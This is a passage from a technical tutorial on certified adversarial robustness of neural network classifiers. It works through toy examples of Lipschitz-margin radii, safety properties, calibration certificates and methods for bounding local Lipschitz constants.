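Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate the argument with a double cone. They plot the lead against the input and draw two straight lines through its value at x, with slopes K_j and −K_j. The graph of the lead has to stay between these lines, so it cannot reach zero before the falling line does, at a distance of g_j(x)/K_j. The lead at x and the constant alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since a lead that followed the falling line exactly would reach zero at that distance.

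The rival that limits the radius need not be the runner-up. Suppose that a network with one input, t, has these scores:

cat = 5

dog = 3 + t

horse = 1 + 8t

At t = 0, the score for "cat" is 2 higher than the score for "dog" and 4 higher than the score for "horse". The gap with "dog" changes at a rate of 1, so it cannot close within a distance of 2. The gap with "horse" changes at a rate of 8, so the guaranteed distance is only 0.5, and the two scores are in fact equal at t = 0.5. Treating each class separately is better than dividing the smallest gap by the largest constant, which would give a distance of only 2/8 = 0.25.

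### Choosing the search radius

The guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball, so a small ball limits the radius even though its constant is small. A larger ball may include steeper slopes, which raise the constant and reduce the radius it can guarantee. The table shows both effects for the toy network at t = 0, where the margin is 2. Each guaranteed radius is either d or the margin divided by the constant, whichever is smaller.

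| Search radius d | Local constant | Guarantee | Q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.54 |

The local constant jumps from 1 to 4 as soon as the ball includes any of the steep piece beyond t = 1, however little. Q rises gradually. For d above 1, the largest rate from the centre is the one to t = d:

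Q = (2 − (5 − 4d)) / d = 4 − 3/d

At d = 1.25 this equals 1.6, and 2/1.6 = 1.25 is exactly the true radius. For very large balls, Q approaches the global constant of 4, and the guarantee falls back towards 0.5.

A guarantee of 0.5 at d = 2 and a guarantee of 1 at d = 1 are both correct lower bounds on the same radius, so one can try several values of d and keep the largest result. The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, takes the largest guarantee over all search radii.

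The search for the best d can be systematic because the constant never decreases as d grows, so the margin divided by the constant never increases. A larger ball may give a better guarantee if that ratio is larger than d, but cannot help if the ratio is smaller than d. For the toy network, the local constant gives its best guarantee, 1, at d = 1, and Q gives its best, 1.25, at d = 1.25.

Xu and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that, for a fixed d, the ball of radius s(x)/Q is safe if that radius is no larger than d. Here s(x) corresponds to the lead. In the toy network at d = 1, s(x)/Q is 2, so the theorem as worded does not apply. The same proof still shows that the ball of radius 1 is safe, so the smaller of s(x)/Q and d is a safe radius in both cases.

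### Why a small constant is not enough

Multiplying both of the toy network's scores by ten keeps the order of the classes the same for every input, so the labels and the true radius don't change. The margin at t = 0 becomes 20 and the global constant becomes 40, so the guaranteed radius is still 20/40 = 0.5. Dividing the original scores by 4 instead gives a margin of 0.5 and a global constant of 1, and the guaranteed radius is again 0.5.

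If a network has a finite Lipschitz constant above 1, dividing all its scores by that constant lowers it to 1 without changing any label. A network with a constant of 1 is therefore not necessarily more robust than one with a constant of 40. The margin alone does not determine the radius either, so only the ratio of the margin to the constant can be interpreted as a distance.

Rescaling the scores changes the guarantee computed from probabilities, because softmax does not scale the probabilities by the same factor. In the toy network, A's probability exceeds B's by about 0.76 at t = 0. This gap changes fastest at the decision boundary, where it changes by 2 per unit of t, half as fast as the lead in scores. The gap's global Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, and the guarantee is 0.76/2 = 0.38. When all scores are multiplied by ten, the gap at t = 0 is almost 1 and its steepest slope is 20,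 so the guarantee drops to 0.05, although the true radius is still 1.25.

| Version of the toy network | Guarantee from scores | Guarantee from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.76/2 = 0.38 |
| Scores multiplied by ten | 20/40 = 0.5 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

A simple way to avoid this is to leave softmax out. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that only the part of the network before softmax matters for the guarantee.

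Probabilities can also give a larger guarantee than scores. Softmax flattens out beyond the decision boundary and the gap can never go below −1, so steep slopes far from the boundary reduce the guarantee less. With Q and d = 2, the original toy network's probabilities give a guarantee of about 0.87, while its scores give 0.8.

Deriving a Lipschitz constant for the probabilities from one for the scores also requires the Lipschitz constant of softmax. Luo and colleagues reduce this constant from the 1 used in earlier work to 1/2, for the ℓ2 norm. The old value was valid, but it made every radius based on it half as large as it could have been.

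### Four versions of the theorem

Hein and Andriushchenko use the local constant of the lead over each rival, which they call the local cross-Lipschitz constant. They measure the lead instead of each score separately because two scores can rise and fall together. For example, adding 10t to both of the toy network's scores leaves the lead unchanged, with a global constant of 4, but gives each score a constant of 10. Those two constants sum to 20, and dividing the margin by 20 gives only 0.1. A sum of separate constants is always a valid limit on the change in the lead, but it does not account for movement that the two scores share.

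They prefer a local constant because a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp changes determine the global constant, while a ball inside a flat region can have a much smaller one. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) gives the related reason that a global constant must also hold for pairs of inputs that are far apart.

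Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires scores with continuous gradients, which rules out ReLUs. In their experiments with neural networks they used a smooth approximation:

σ_α(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx))

As α grows, this approaches max(0, x). Weng and colleagues remove the restriction with a proof that needs only a Lipschitz constant for each lead. They extend the slope formula to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes, which measure the rate of change moving away from a point in a given direction. They also state a targeted version, which uses the lead over one chosen rival class.

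Tsuzuku and colleagues take the constant of the whole list of scores at once. If L is its global constant, with ℓ2 distances for both inputs and scores, then the label is safe within

margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 comes from converting a movement of the whole list into a fall in the lead. After a step of size ‖δ‖, the list has moved by at most L·‖δ‖. Suppose that this limit is 1, that the top score falls by a and that a rival's score rises by b. Then a² + b² can be at most 1, and the lead shrinks by a + b:

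| Top score falls by | Rival's score rises by | Lead shrinks by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |

The lead shrinks most, by √2, when the movement is split evenly between the two scores. This factor depends on the norm, and Brau and colleagues give it as 2^(1/q) for ℓp distances, where q is again the dual of p. It is 2 for ℓ∞, where both scores can move by the full amount, and 1 for ℓ1, where the two movements together can't exceed that amount.

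In the toy network, B's score never moves, so the worst case never happens. The list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 4, and the formula gives 2/(√2 × 4), or about 0.35, instead of 0.5. If we set A's score to half the lead and B's to minus half, the leads stay the same, but the constant falls to 2.83 and the formula gives 0.5. Adding 10t to both original scores also leaves the leads unchanged, but it raises the constant and reduces the guarantee to 0.1.

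A second formula by Tsuzuku and colleagues avoids much of this waste. A network's last layer usually computes each score as a weighted sum of the same features. If w_c and w_j are the weights for two classes, and L_sub is the constant of everything before the last layer, then the lead of c over j has a constant of at most

L_sub · ‖w_c − w_j‖₂

Suppose that L_sub is 2 and that there are two features, with weights (3, 0) for "cat" and (3, 1) for "dog". The first feature has the same weight for both classes, so the difference between the weight vectors has length 1, and the second formula gives the lead a constant of at most 2. The first formula multiplies L_sub by the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a distance, about 4.3, and then by √2. The result is about 12.2, which gives a radius about one-sixth as large. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the second formula in their experiments.

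Xu and colleagues take Q of an expression s over the network's output probabilities. For robustness, they use

s(x) = f_a(x) − f_b(x) − ε

where a and b are two labels and ε is the smallest acceptable gap. To capture attacks that may produce any wrong label, they choose a as the top class at the centre and b as the runner-up there. But their theorem concludes that the label does not change at all, and comparing one pair of classes is not enough for that. For the network with the scores 5, 3 + t and 1 + 8t, with ε = 0 and d = 1, the expression compares "cat" with "dog" and gives a radius of about 0.83. The label has already changed to "horse" just beyond 0.5. The theorem becomes correct if s uses the smallest gap over all the rivals, or if one applies it to every rival and keeps the smallest radius.

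With a positive ε, s is negative whenever the gap is below ε, even on inputs where the original class still leads by a little. The resulting guarantee is stricter than one for the label alone. They also suggest that a positive ε could pick out inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, but it does not do this.

The four versions differ as follows:

| Source | What the constant belongs to | Inputs it compares |
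|---|---|---|
| Hein and Andriushchenko | The lead over each rival | Any two in the ball |
| Weng and colleagues | The lead over each rival | Any two, either everywhere or in the ball |
| Tsuzuku and colleagues | The whole list of scores, or the lead through the last layer's weights | Any two |
| Xu and colleagues | An expression over the probabilities | The centre and any other in the ball |

All of these guarantees require a constant at least as large as the true one. A search for steep slopes may miss the steepest, and then it gives only an estimate of the radius.

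### When the guarantee is exact

If every score is a weighted sum of the inputs, each lead has the same slope everywhere, and all three constants are equal. Hein and Andriushchenko show that the guarantee is then the exact distance to the decision boundary:

r(x) = min over rivals j of g_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q

For a margin of 2 and a difference in weights of (3, −4), this gives a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ1 norm, 0.4 in ℓ2 and about 0.29 in ℓ∞. The formula allows the inputs to take any value. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the nearest boundary point may not be a valid image, and the true radius can be larger. Hein and Andriushchenko also derive a version with this restriction.

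A classifier does not have to be linear for the guarantee to be exact. Its lead could equal the signed distance to the boundary, which is the distance to the boundary with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. For the toy network's labels, this would be

lead of A over B = 1.25 − t

The new lead gives every input the same label as before, so the true radii don't change. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so the margin divided by the constant is now the exact radius at any starting point: 4.25 at t = −3, 1.25 at t = 0 and 0.75 at t = 2. Whether a guarantee is tight therefore depends on the scores that determine the labels, and two classifiers that give every input the same label can have very different certified radii.

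Brau and colleagues call classifiers built on this principle signed distance classifiers. With two classes, a lead that is zero on the boundary and has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 never exceeds the distance to the boundary. It equals that distance only if it rises at a rate of 1 along the entire shortest path from the boundary. Otherwise, the guaranteed radius is smaller than the distance.

A straight line from the lead at the centre down to zero at the true radius can be used to test whether Q's guarantee is exact. If the lead stays on or above this line in every direction, and never rises faster than the line falls, Q gives the exact radius when d is set to that radius. In the toy network, the line is 2 − 1.6t. At t = 1, the lead is 1, which is above the line's value of 0.4.

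### Where distance gets lost

Now suppose that the margin drops sharply at first and then levels off:

margin = 2 − 4·max(0, t) + 3.5·max(0, t − 0.25)

The margin falls from 2 to 1 between t = 0 and t = 0.25, then by only 0.5 per unit until it reaches zero at t = 2.25, the true radius. Because the steep part is right next to the input, the rate of change from the centre is already 4 in the smallest ball, and larger balls cannot lower it. So Q is 4 for every search radius d, and the radius it guarantees is never more than 2/4 = 0.5. The local and global constants are also 4.

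Steep rises in the margin also shrink the guaranteed radius. Q and the other constants count changes in both directions, although only a fall in the margin can change the label. If a margin of 2 falls by 1 per unit to the right of the input and rises by 10 per unit to its left, the true radius is 2, but the constants are 10 and the guaranteed radius is 0.2. The proof needs only a limit on the fall from the centre, so a version of Q that ignored rises would give the true radius of 2 here. It would still give 0.5 for the margin that drops sharply at first.

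Hein and Andriushchenko's proof contains a finer bound that they do not carry into the final theorem. To let a rival catch up, a change δ has to satisfy

‖δ‖ ≥ lead at the centre / average slope along the path

where the slope at each point of the path is the dual norm of the lead's gradient. In the toy network, the path from 0 to 1.25 has a slope of 1 for a distance of 1 and a slope of 4 for a distance of 0.25. The average is 1.6, and 2/1.6 is again the exact radius. The average depends on the path, however, and a ball contains infinitely many paths. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replace it with the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, which turns the bound into the local constant.

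Limiting the slope separately at different distances from the centre can keep more of the detail. For the margin that drops sharply at first, the limit is 4 up to a distance of 0.25 and falls to 0.5 beyond it. The margin starts at 2 and can fall by at most 1 over the first stretch. The remaining 1 lasts for another 2 units, so the guarantee reaches the true radius of 2.25. This approach requires proving a limit for each band of distances instead of one for the whole ball.

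In real networks, calculating the constant can cause an even larger loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four distances for a small network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel images. The first three are the margin divided by an upper bound on the constant calculated from the network's layers, by the global constant, and by the local constant. The fourth is the distance at which an attack called DeepFool changed the label. They could not compute the true global and local constants, so they used the steepest slopes they found.

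| Step from one distance to the next | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Calculated bound to global constant | 39.9 |
| Global constant to local constant | 1.13 |
| Local constant to attack distance | 1.82 |

The three ratios multiply to about 82, which agrees with the same network's median guaranteed radius of 0.012 and median attack distance of 0.97. A radius of 0.012 covers a change of one brightness step in about nine pixels. By these estimates, replacing the global constant with the local one would increase the guaranteed radius by only 13%, while an exact global constant would increase it almost fortyfold.

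The individual ratios are less certain than their product. Steeper slopes may exist where the search did not reach, and the global constant is especially hard to estimate this way because it covers every possible input. The nearest input with a different label may also be closer than the one DeepFool found.

Hein and Andriushchenko report a larger benefit from local limits, which were up to eight times smaller than the global ones in their experiments. But they calculated the global limit by adding separate limits for the two scores and multiplying limits for the layers, while they calculated the local limit from a formula for the lead of a network with one hidden layer. Part of the factor of eight therefore comes from the better calculation rather than the smaller region.

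## Radii for uncertainty and for unwanted confidence

A radius can also measure how far an input can move before the network becomes unsure, or before the probability of some class rises too high. Xu and colleagues treat these risks the same way as a change of label. They describe each risk with a safety property, an expression s(x) calculated from the network's output probabilities that should be negative whenever the risk is present. The maximum safe radius is then the radius of the largest ball around the input in which s is never negative.

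They give three safety properties:

| Intended risk | Safety property s(x) |
|---|---|
| Another class catches up | f_a(x) − f_b(x) − ε |
| The network becomes unsure | −(1/m) · Σ log(m · f_l(x)) − ε |
| A class becomes too probable | f_l(x) − ε |

The sum runs over all m classes, and the user chooses a separate ε for each property.

The proof that turns a margin into a guaranteed distance works for all of them, because it needs only a quantity that is positive at the centre and changes by at most Q per unit of distance from there. With s(x) in place of the margin, it gives

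safe radius ≥ min { d, s(x)/Q }

where d is again the search radius. Q is finite for any expression that is Lipschitz on the ball.

The logarithm in the uncertainty property looks like a problem, because its slope has no limit near zero. But if softmax computes the probabilities, we can rewrite the property in terms of the scores z_1, …, z_m:

−(1/m) · Σ log(m · f_l) = log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_m)) − average score − log m

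If no score changes faster than K, this expression changes more slowly than 2K, so the guarantee applies.

For the toy network at t = 0, the expression is about 0.434, so s(x) is 0.414 with ε = 0.02. Within a search radius of 1.25, Q is 0.381, so the guaranteed radius is 0.414/0.381, or about 1.09. The true distance at which s turns negative is 1.15. The labelling function with a threshold of 0.2 also starts to return 0 there, so the property works well in this case.

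However, the proof takes s as given, so it does not guarantee that s is negative on the inputs where it should be. With more than two classes, the s for the uncertainty property is often not negative on those inputs, and the s for rising probabilities has the wrong sign.

### Near-ties that count as certain

The uncertainty property uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

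D(p‖q) = Σ p_l · log(p_l / q_l)

Swapping p and q generally changes the divergence. In Xu and colleagues' formula, p is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the m classes a probability of 1/m, and q is the network's output. The divergence is 0 if the output is uniform. Since every class has the same weight in the sum, a single output probability close to zero can make the divergence arbitrarily large, even if that class has nothing to do with the network's decision.

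Here are four possible outputs for three classes, with the divergence in both directions:

| Probabilities | Lead of the top class | D(uniform‖output) | D(output‖uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.002 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the output probabilities are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, the top two classes tie, so the labelling function returns 0. Yet under Xu and colleagues' formula, this output counts as more certain than one that gives a single class a probability of 0.90. If the third probability falls to one in a million and the other two stay equal, the divergence rises to about 4.

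With the divergence reversed, the 0.90 output scores higher than the tie, but the tie still scores higher than the output with a clear lead of 0.40. Neither direction matches the definition of an uncertainty example, because both measure how far the whole distribution is from uniform.

This can make a radius far too large. Suppose that a network with one input has these scores:

cat = 2 − t

dog = t

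horse = −6

At t = 0, the network favours "cat". With a threshold of 0.2, its label becomes 0 at about t = 0.8 and "dog" at about t = 1.2. The divergence is lowest at t = 1, where "cat" and "dog" tie exactly, but it is still 1.93 because "horse" is so improbable. With ε = 0.02, the uncertainty property is therefore positive everywhere, and the radius is infinite despite the tie.

At these settings, the formula's radius can be larger than the defined radius but never smaller. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about divergences, implies that the top two probabilities differ by less than 0.2 whenever the divergence is below 0.02, so every input with a negative s also gets the label 0.

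The formula does fit Xu and colleagues' other description of uncertainty examples, as inputs near the point where all the decision boundaries meet. Their search found images on which the divergence was almost zero, and these are uncertainty examples under either description if a person can still label them. A radius based on the formula measures the distance to such an input, but an input on which the network's top two labels are almost tied may be much closer.

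Xu and colleagues also suggest replacing the uniform distribution with the output on some other input y that the user considers risky:

s(x, y) = −(1/m) · Σ log(f_l(x) / f_l(y)) − ε

The quantity s is meant to be negative when the network's decision on x is too close to its decision on y. But the weights are still 1/m, so the sum only compares how far each output is from uniform. If the outputs are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the sum is zero and s is −ε, as if the two decisions were identical. Using the probabilities f_l(y) as weights would give an actual divergence between the outputs, about 2.46 in this example.

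### Measuring the gap between the top two classes

A property that matches the labelling function is simpler:

s(x) = highest probability − second-highest probability − ε

The value s is negative when the lead is smaller than ε and zero when the lead equals ε. The network's label is 0 in both cases. If no class's probability changes faster than K, the lead cannot change faster than 2K, so the same guarantee applies. The lead has kinks where two classes swap places, but Q does not require a gradient.

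For the network with scores 2 − t, t and −6, this property turns negative at about t = 0.8, as it should. If s is never negative in a ball, the label is also constant there, because a band of label 0 surrounds every decision boundary.

Uncertainty does not need its own formula, because the robustness property with a positive ε gives the same radius as the gap between the top two class scores, as long as the property covers every rival class.

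### A probability that rises

In a reachability example, the probability of some class j has risen by at least ε. For this risk, Xu and colleagues use the property f_j(x̂) − ε, which is negative when the probability of class j is *below* ε.

In the earlier example, a small change to a photograph of skin raises the probability of "malignant" from 0.05 to 0.40. With ε = 0.30, the property is −0.25 for the original photograph and +0.10 for the altered one, so it indicates a risk before the rise and none afterwards.

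Changing the sign and measuring from the original probability corrects this:

s(x̂) = f_j(x) + ε − f_j(x̂)

Here f_j(x) is the fixed probability at the centre. The property is now 0.30 for the original photograph and −0.05 for the altered one. If the user wants an absolute ceiling instead, such as the clinic's limit of 0.30, the property is 0.30 − f_j(x̂), which is 0.25 for the original and −0.10 for the altered photograph.

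Q depends only on the size of a change in s, so neither the new sign nor the added constant affects it. A value of Q calculated for the original property is still valid, and only the number divided by Q changes. If Q is 0.5 per unit of distance, the probability cannot rise by 0.30 within a distance of 0.30/0.5 = 0.6, and it cannot exceed the ceiling of 0.30 within 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

With two classes, we can also apply the original property to the other class. "Malignant" exceeds 0.30 exactly when "benign" falls below 0.70, so f_benign − 0.70 gives the same result as the ceiling. With more classes, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the other classes. The original property is also right for a different risk, that a class that ought to stay probable drops below a minimum.

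Some certificates fix the ball first and then bound the scores inside it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines a certified lower bound as a number no higher than the lowest score a class can reach in the ball, and a certified upper bound as a number no lower than the highest. If the scores are probabilities and the upper bound for "malignant" is 0.28, no image in the ball can reach the clinic's limit. The label is constant throughout the ball if the top class's lower bound is higher than every rival's upper bound.

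### Certifying calibration

Thresholds such as 0.2 and 0.30 are hard to interpret unless you can trust the network's probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives its chosen label, matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, we group predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

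Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all scores by a number T before softmax. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that this, like any rescaling of the scores, leaves the certified radius for the label unchanged. But it does change radii for uncertainty. If we divide the toy network's scores by 2, the label still changes at 1.25, but the distance from t = 0 to the first undecided input falls from 1.15 to 1.05. If we divide them by 5, the network is already undecided at t = 0.

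Chiron and colleagues used this connection to train calibrated networks with a known Lipschitz constant. After each round of training, they calculated the best T and divided the permitted constant by it. The calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.79%, compared with 23.02% for a badly underconfident network whose constant they fixed at 1. These figures are for unaltered photographs, and the certified radii guarantee only that the label stays the same.

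An attack can severely worsen a classifier's calibration without changing any predicted label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, lowering the probability of the true class while preserving the network's label. With the change limited to 2/255, a size usually quoted for the ℓ∞ norm, the calibration error rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. Accuracy stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

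To limit this damage, Emde and colleagues start with two guarantees for each image: the label is constant in an ℓ2 ball, and the confidence stays between a lower and an upper limit. They then look for the worst combination of confidences across the dataset. This combination is easy to find for the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. It has the lower limit for every correct prediction and the upper limit for every wrong one.

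Suppose a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.8, which stays between 0.6 and 0.9 under attack, and a wrong one has a confidence of 0.7, which stays between 0.5 and 0.85. The average Brier score of the two predictions is 0.265 without an attack and at most 0.441 with one.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin and alter the averages in both bins. Emde and colleagues write the worst-case error as a mixed-integer program and solve it approximately. The solver may miss the worst combination of confidences, so the results are estimates, not proven bounds.

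The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The last column gives results for the better of two training methods that use attacks on calibration.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case calibration error, ordinary adversarial training | With calibration attacks in training |
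|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 47.08% |

At a radius of 0.5, more than half the images still have a certified correct label, but the confidence in those labels could be off by almost 50 percentage points on average. The new training methods help mainly at the larger radii. Each row includes only images whose label is certified at that radius, so the rows cover different sets of images.

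In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to medical images without retraining. For each confidence bin, they add up three numbers: the calibration error on unaltered images, an allowance for the limited sample, and the most that confidence could change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. They estimate the third number from the steepest slope of the confidence at any unaltered image in the bin.

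The slope can be steeper elsewhere in the ball than at the centre, so the slope at the centre is not an upper limit. In the toy network at t = −1, the confidence is 0.88 and the slope is zero, so this method would allow for no change at any distance, but the confidence falls to 0.5 by t = 1.25. The allowance for the limited sample also covers only chance differences between samples, not the drop in accuracy that an attack can cause by changing labels.

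In experiments on eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images, the limits held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformer networks under four attacks and random noise. They were often loose, though. For the two smaller transformers, the limit differed from the measured error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale where the error cannot exceed 1. On three datasets whose training and test images differed, the limits held less often, and for a ResNet-18 under the strongest attacks they held in only 23% of bins.

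## Upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant

A guaranteed radius must be computed from an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Suppose someone measures the toy network's slope at a few points near t = 0, finds nothing steeper than 1, and uses 1 as the constant for a search radius of 2. The margin of 2 then seems to guarantee a radius of 2/1 = 2, but the label changes at 1.25. Overestimating the constant is less harmful because it only makes the guaranteed radius smaller than it could be.

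### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the logic problems behind complete verification. According to Luo and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating it is intractable if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Under this widely believed conjecture, the time needed to solve the hardest of those logic problems grows exponentially with the number of variables.

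The difficulty is to know which hidden units can be on at the same time. Take a network with one input and this lead:

lead = 2 − max(0, t) + max(0, −t − 0.5)

Each unit contributes a slope of −1 when it is on, so the slope would be −2 if both could be on together. But the first unit is on only when t is above 0 and the second only when t is below −0.5, so they are never on together and the true constant is 1. This is easy to check by hand for two units, but with hundreds of units, ruling out the impossible combinations is a computationally hard logic problem.

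LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, does this with a mixed-integer solver. It represents each ReLU with an on-off switch, as the exact methods for the safe radius do, and writes the slope in terms of these switches. In the toy network, the slope of A's lead is −a1 − 3·a2, where a1 and a2 are the switches of the two hidden units. The solver searches the ball for the input whose switches give the steepest slope. In a deeper network, a switch multiplies a slope that depends on other switches, but linear inequalities can still express the product exactly because each switch is either 0 or 1.

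LipMIP works for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and its running time can grow exponentially. However, its mixed-integer solver maintains an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant as it runs, so stopping it early still gives a valid bound.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest upper bound is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. For the ℓ2 norm, a layer's factor is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. A ReLU never stretches a distance, so its factor is 1.

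In the toy network, moving t by 1 moves the inputs of both hidden units by 1, which is an ℓ2 distance of √2. The last layer computes 2 − h1 − 3·h2, which stretches distances by at most √(1² + 3²) = √10. The product, √2 · √10 ≈ 4.47, guarantees a radius of 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45, while the true global constant of 4 guarantees 0.5.

The product is too large because the change that reaches a layer may not be in the direction that layer stretches most. The toy network's first layer moves both units equally, in the direction (1, 1), but the last layer responds most strongly to changes in the direction (1, 3). The cosine of the angle between these directions is about 0.894, and multiplying the product, about 4.47, by this cosine gives exactly 4.

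SeqLip, a method by Virmaux and Scaman, makes this correction for each pair of neighbouring layers, accounting for the activations between them. If the layers were wide and the directions they stretch most were random and independent, each correction would reduce the bound by a factor of about π. Luo and colleagues point out that the layers of real networks are not independent.

SeqLip has to find the on-off pattern that best aligns two layers, and the number of patterns doubles with every unit. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, ran it on random ReLU networks. With 10 units per layer, it finished within three seconds even on 25-layer networks, but with 20 units per layer, it exceeded their ten-minute limit on networks with only five layers. Virmaux and Scaman also used a faster, greedy search. However, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation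 of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the greedy result may be smaller than the true constant, in which case it provides no guarantee.

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block's Lipschitz constant is K, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + K. This bound can be a large overestimate. For example, a block that computes −x/2 has K = 0.5, so the bound is 1.5, but the sum is x/2, whose constant is 0.5.

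The product of the norms does not depend on the input. Suppose we need a bound only for t between −1 and 1. The second hidden unit receives t − 1, which is never positive there, so we can delete the unit. The remaining unit has weights of 1 and −1, so the bound drops from 4.47 to 1 and the guaranteed radius rises from 0.45 to 1.

### Bounding the slopes inside a ball

Fast-Lip, which Weng and other researchers introduced in 2018, applies this idea to every unit in a ReLU network. For a network with one hidden layer it works as follows:

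1. Calculate a range for each hidden unit's input over the whole ball.
2. Sort the units into those that are always on, those that are always off, and those that may be either.
3. For each input number k, add up the slopes that pass through the always-on units, and call the sum C_k.
4. For the units that may be on or off, add up the negative slopes to get L_k and the positive slopes to get U_k.

The slope with respect to input k then lies between C_k + L_k and C_k + U_k, so its size is at most

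max(|C_k + L_k|, |C_k + U_k|)

Taking the dual norm of these maximum sizes gives a bound on the local constant. For the toy network with d = 2, both units may be on or off. C is 0, L is −1 − 3 = −4 and U is 0, so the bound is 4, which is exact. (Luo and colleagues print the formula without the absolute values, which would give 0 here.)

The method can overestimate the local Lipschitz constant for two reasons. It treats the units as independent, so it gives 2 instead of 1 for the lead's example of two units that are never on together. It also finds the steepest slope for each input coordinate separately. If the gradient is (1, 0) in one part of the ball and (0, 1) in another, the method combines them into (1, 1), whose ℓ2 norm is 1.41, although no actual gradient has a norm above 1.

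In deeper networks, the calculation continues layer by layer, with ranges of slopes in place of single weights. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because every step combines extremes that may never occur together. RecurJac (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also computes upper and lower bounds on the Jacobian, the table of every score's slope with respect to every input. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* uses linear bounds instead of fixed ranges, which partly account for different units depending on the same input.

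Cutting the ball into pieces recovers more of this information. For the lead with two units that are never on together, with d = 1, we can cut the interval from −1 to 1 at t = −0.25. The first unit is then off throughout the left piece, and the second is off throughout the right piece. The bound is 1 in each piece, so it is 1 for the whole interval, which is the exact value. This technique is called branch and bound. *LipBaB* uses it to compute exact constants, and the bound-propagation method also supports it. Each cut adds another piece to check, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially if many units remain unsettled.

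### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, bounds the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The only fact it uses about each activation function is that the slope between any two points lies within known limits, which are 0 and 1 for a ReLU. It then searches for an algebraic proof that limits how fast the network's output can change.

For the toy network, the proof is short enough to write out. Suppose t changes by s, and as a result h1 changes by u and h2 by v. The limits on the slopes mean that u and v lie between 0 and s, so

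u(s − u) ≥ 0 and v(s − v) ≥ 0

The lead changes by an amount of size |u + 3v|. Multiplying everything out confirms that

16s² − (u + 3v)² = 8·u(s − u) + 24·v(s − v) + (4s − u − 3v)² + 6(u − v)²

No term on the right can be negative, so (u + 3v)² is at most 16s², and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4.

The hard part is finding the multipliers 8 and 24. Such numbers can be found by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that can include the constraint that the remainder is a sum of squares. LipSDP minimises the constant, 16 in this example, and takes its square root.

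LipSDP-Neuron chooses a separate multiplier for each hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for all the units in a layer, which is faster but less accurate. Their results for the toy network, compared with the product of layer norms, are:

| Method | Bound on the global constant | Guaranteed radius at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4.47 | 0.45 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 4.24 | 0.47 |
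| LipSDP-Neuron | 4 | 0.5 |

LipSDP-Neuron is not always exact. For the example network in the lead, whose two units are never on together, it gives a bound of 2 because limits on individual slopes do not rule out both units being on.

Fazlyab and colleagues also propose a version with an extra multiplier for every pair of units. It relies on a rule that is false for ReLUs: that the difference between two units' outputs can change by no more than the difference between their inputs. Consider the lead

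2 − max(0, t) + max(0, t − 1)
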